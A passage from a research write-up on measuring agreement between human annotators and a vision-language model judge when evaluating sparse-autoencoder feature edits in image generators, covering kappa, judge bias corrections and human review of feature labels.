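Chance agreement is lower here because the raters spread their answers over more labels. Agreeing half the time is therefore better than it would be on a yes-or-no question, but still poor.

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer is very common. Suppose two people each report a change in 5 of 100 images, but choose different images. They agree on 90 images, but the agreement expected by chance is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is slightly negative. This is reasonable, since they agree on none of the changes. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, studies should report it with the raw agreement and the frequency of each label. Kappa also doesn't reveal mistakes that both raters make.

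Kappa between pairs of human annotators ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 when pooled across the five experiments with three annotators, and from 0.60 to 0.86 within single experiments. The pooled figures mostly reflect one experiment, on the position of objects, which supplied 960 of the 1,524 items.

### How one model judge compared with people

The model judge was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a vision-language model. It received an English translation of the annotators' instructions and the same prompt and images, again without the condition. It wrote one sentence describing what it saw and then chose a label. For questions about colour, the researchers also told it to check first whether the object was still recognisable.

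The model relabelled all ten experiments, but the published comparison covers 3,619 items, including only 960 of the 1,440 on objects' usual colours. The last two columns give average agreement for the experiments with three annotators.

| Experiment | Items | Model and reported human label | Kappa | Model and each annotator | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" features, early or late | 72 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
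| Bat, concept or context features | 288 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Dog suppressor | 144 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Animal or baseball "bat" | 60 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Position of objects | 960 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Usual colour of an object | 960 | 0.88 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Reflections | 255 | 0.63 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Colour leakage | 160 | 0.81 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Counting | 400 | 0.72 | 0.67 | – | – |
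| Negation | 320 | 0.997 | 0.99 | – | – |

In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement between people is a better standard than perfect agreement, because people also disagree. On position, the model's agreement with people was 0.72, close to the 0.74 between two people.

The bat was the exception. After the edit to its context features, annotators labeled the object as bat-shaped but no longer a baseball bat in 87.5% of the images, while the model judge did so in only 37.5%. Across the whole experiment, the model judge labeled 53 of 114 such objects as clear bats. The annotators agreed with each other on 79% of the items, so the question was not too vague to answer with some consistency.

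One possible explanation is that the words "a baseball bat" in the prompt influenced the model more than people. Having the model relabel the images without the prompt would test this. Whatever the cause, the same judge was nearly perfect at reporting whether a cat was present and poor at reporting whether a stick was still a bat. A judge's good score on one question is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, even when the images come from the same generator.

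The results for reflections are harder to interpret. Of the 85 images where the researchers suppressed the earlier of two reflection features, the annotator judged the reflection removed or weakened in 44, and the model in 16. With only one annotator, it's unclear whether the annotator's or the model's judgments were off. The model's object counts often differed from the annotator's, but the two were within one of each other on 96% of images.

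Using the model's labels changed most reported success rates by at most 7 percentage points, and average counts by at most 0.4 objects. Besides the bat and the reflections, two results shifted more. At the highest steering strength for position, the share of ruined images fell from 92.5% to 71.3%. At the higher strength for colour leakage, the share of blue objects that turned red rose from 20% to 32.5%.

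Every main comparison kept its direction when the model's labels replaced the annotator's, but one lost statistical significance. The annotator found fewer destroyed objects when features were chosen using the attribution graph than when they were chosen by co-activation, a difference of 7.9 points. With the model's labels, the difference was 2.5 points. The two methods also did not differ significantly in how often they produced the right colour, so the model's labels alone would have given little reason to prefer the graph on FLUX.1[schnell].

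### How a biased judge changes a comparison

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that it accepts a true success, and its specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it rejects a true failure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which deals with language models that grade text, write the expected share of successes that the judge reports as

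$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the true share. A judge that misses 10% of successes and accepts 30% of failures reports too many successes when the true rate is below 75%, and too few when it is above.

How a judge's errors affect a comparison between two methods depends on whether it makes the same errors on both. In these invented cases, methods A and B both try to remove a cat.

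| Judge's errors | True success, A and B | Sensitivity, A and B | Specificity, A and B | Reported success, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 80%, 50% | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 | 78%, 60% |
| More lenient with B | 50%, 50% | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6 | 50%, 65% |
| Stricter with A | 60%, 50% | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.8 | 44%, 55% |

With equal errors, a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 18, because it is multiplied by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$ (Youden's J), which is 0.6 here. Equal errors can make a difference too small to detect, but they can't reverse it as long as $J$ is positive.

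Judge errors are worse when their rates differ between methods. In the second case, method B might leave a blurred cat whenever it fails. The judge often misses these cats, so B falsely appears to lead by 15 points. In the third, method A might replace the cat with a cushion of similar shape. The judge classifies some of the cushions as cats, so A appears worse than B even though it is better. This is a realistic danger when researchers compare interventions, because different edits often fail in different ways.

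If people label a sample of the images, researchers can estimate the error rates and correct the result:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the first case, B's reported 60% becomes $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 50\%$, the correct value. However, the correction needs many human labels. With 100 true successes and 100 true failures in the human-labeled sample, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about ±9 points for B, no matter how many more images the judge labels. That is larger than the 7.9-point difference in destroyed objects.

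A judge's error rates on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with language models that answered biology questions, where one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores can reverse the result and still produce a convincing confidence interval. In a simulation where the judge's quality differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

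### When only a model has judged the images

Qwen was the only rater for Mazur and colleagues' results on FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The graph's rate of producing the requested colour was 19 points higher than co-activation's on the first model and 24 points higher on the second. On FLUX.1[schnell], the colour rates from Qwen and the human annotator differed by at most 7 points. Even if both rates in a comparison moved 7 points toward each other, a 19-point lead would shrink only to 5 points.

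This makes the direction of the result fairly credible, though the argument assumes Qwen's errors carry over to other generators. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 ruins objects in ways Qwen tends to miss, the figures for destroyed objects could be further off. Labelling a few hundred images from each model by hand would take little work compared with the tracing.

In other studies, it is reasonable to trust a model judge most on plain questions, such as whether an image contains a cat, and least on questions of degree, such as whether a reflection has weakened. A large difference that a second, unrelated judge also finds deserves more trust than a small one. But a second model judge can't replace human raters, since it may make the same mistakes as the first.

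### Human studies of edits and labels

A few other studies have asked people to judge edits made through SAE features. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) examined a diffusion model after UCE, an editing method, had erased the concept "cat". Intervening on SAE features brought cats back in many images, which suggests that the erasure had not removed everything the model needs to draw them. Three raters judged 80 images, 20 for each condition. They judged separately whether the cat was recognisable, whether the setting and the other things in the prompt were right, and whether the relations in the scene were right.

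| Condition | Cat recognisable | Other contents right | Relations right | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| After erasure | 1 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Erasure, random control edit | 2 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Erasure, SAE edit | 12 | 17 | 16 | 10 |

Each of the first three columns counts images that a majority approved. The last column counts images that at least two raters each approved on all three questions, which is stricter because the majorities in the other columns can consist of different people. The control edit rules out the possibility that any change of that size would bring back a cat. With 20 images per condition, the true rate for the SAE edit could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, but it is clearly higher than the control's. Human raters checked only cats and one erasure method, and an object detector judged the rest of the benchmark.

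Asking about the scene separately is better than asking whether an edit "worked", because an edit that restored the cat but wrecked the room would fail. For *CASL* (2026), a method that edits images through sparse features aligned with named concepts, ten participants also gave separate ratings for how well the picture matched a description such as "smiling", from 1 to 10, and how well it preserved the person's identity. A 10 was the best score on the first scale but meant a completely different person on the second, so a participant who forgot the switch would reverse the result for identity. People may also use the numbers differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8.

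Human ratings of SAE labels for image generators seem rarer than human ratings of edits. Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check labels for GAN units in 2018, but Surkov and colleagues relied mostly on CLIP for SDXL Turbo. To test whether a label described its feature's effect, they generated images from an empty prompt with only that feature switched on. The average CLIP similarity between these images and the labels was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for images that activated the features naturally. This is encouraging, but CLIP is too coarse to replace human ratings.

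*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers a useful design from research on language models. Five raters judged 150 features from one model and seven judged 192 from another, without knowing which of two kinds of SAE each feature came from. They had to write an explanation, if they could find one, before answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable. Each rater judged features from both kinds of SAE at every location in the network, so a strict rater lowered the scores of both.

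Those raters concentrated on the inputs that activated a feature most. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), also titled *Beyond Top Activations*, instead collected crowd workers' ratings of inputs across the whole range of activation, for two vision models that do not generate images. Most images barely activate a given neuron, so sampling images uniformly would waste most of the ratings. The researchers showed the more informative images more often and gave each of them less weight in the average, which cut the cost about thirtyfold. A statistical method that accounts for raters' mistakes then cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. The same approach should work for FLUX features, since a computer can already record how strongly each image activates a feature.

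### Choosing which labels people should check

Even at a thirtieth of the cost, people can't check 1.57 million labels, so they need to know which ones are doubtful. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that selects doubtful labels for review and tested it on 16,384 SAE features from the language model Gemma 2 9B.

Three language models each write a label for every feature, and each label receives three automated scores. The system also measures how closely the three labels agree. An expert then sorts the features by whether the label is good, the label misses a pattern in the form or context of the words, or the feature itself is flawed. Some flawed features respond to inputs with nothing in common, while others split one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words that begin with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked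 accurate by itself, and an expert found the problem only by comparing the two features.

The system first shows the expert typical cases and trains a small classifier on the answers. It then shows the cases the classifier is least certain about, and finally those where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. Once its predictions stabilize, the classifier labels the remaining features.

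Three experts each made 138 to 168 decisions in about two hours. The researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 features labelled by Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers. They measured success by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
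| One expert and the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's own decisions only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's classifier only | 0.23–0.29 |

The experts' own decisions were much better than the classifier's, so the system is better at directing people's attention than at extending their judgements to other features. The gain from adding experts comes mostly from replacing the classifier's labels with human ones. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert had labelled, so the figure of 0.62 for three experts doesn't apply to the other 16,000 or so. The set also reflects one researcher's view, formed with help from a model, so it isn't a true answer key.

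The expert reviewers were better than the automated scores at identifying features that responded to nothing coherent. They identified 67% to 87% of these features in their sessions, while the scores alone identified 10% and rated 58% as well explained. But the experts were stricter about good labels, recognising 55% to 75% of them, compared with 84% for the scores.

The order in which the experts saw the evidence also mattered. One expert read the models' labels before the text that activated each feature, and later had to reverse three decisions. In one case, this expert rejected a label after searching for the word "missing" and finding few examples, then realised that phrases such as "citation omitted" fitted it. The two experts who read the text first did not make this kind of mistake. People reviewing image labels should likewise see the pictures before the proposed label.

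A version for FLUX could have three vision-language models label each feature and have people review the disagreements. People should also review a random sample of the agreements, because the models may share a bias. Ferrando and colleagues noticed the bias towards animal labels in vision encoders by reading through features themselves, then had Gemma 3 count how often it occurred. People are well suited to noticing unexpected patterns like this, and a model can then count them if someone checks a sample of the results.

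### What human raters cannot settle

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but people often disagree too. Kappa between the DECODE experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, below most of the figures for Mazur and colleagues' annotators. The experts had a harder question, and they differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label good. Adding raters can average out such differences, but it doesn't help when the question itself is unclear. Mazur and colleagues had no yes-or-no test of success for artistic style, so they left their watercolour example out of the blind study.

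Time also limits human rating. The blind study of ten experiments needed 7,147 judgements, counting each annotator's separately. At an assumed 20 seconds each, they would take about 40 hours.

People also tend to notice familiar things. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers described language model features and rated how interpretable they were. They often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Similarly, people looking at a set of pictures might name the object and overlook its position, the lighting or a diagonal arrangement. A low rating may therefore mean that the feature is unclear, or only that people have no ready word for the property. Practice trials with features for position or composition would help distinguish these explanations.

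Finally, raters judge the picture, not the mechanism that produced it. Three people can agree that a cat has disappeared, but the picture doesn't show whether the edit removed the network's representation of the cat or disrupted something else the network needed to draw one. Adding raters would only increase confidence that the cat is gone.
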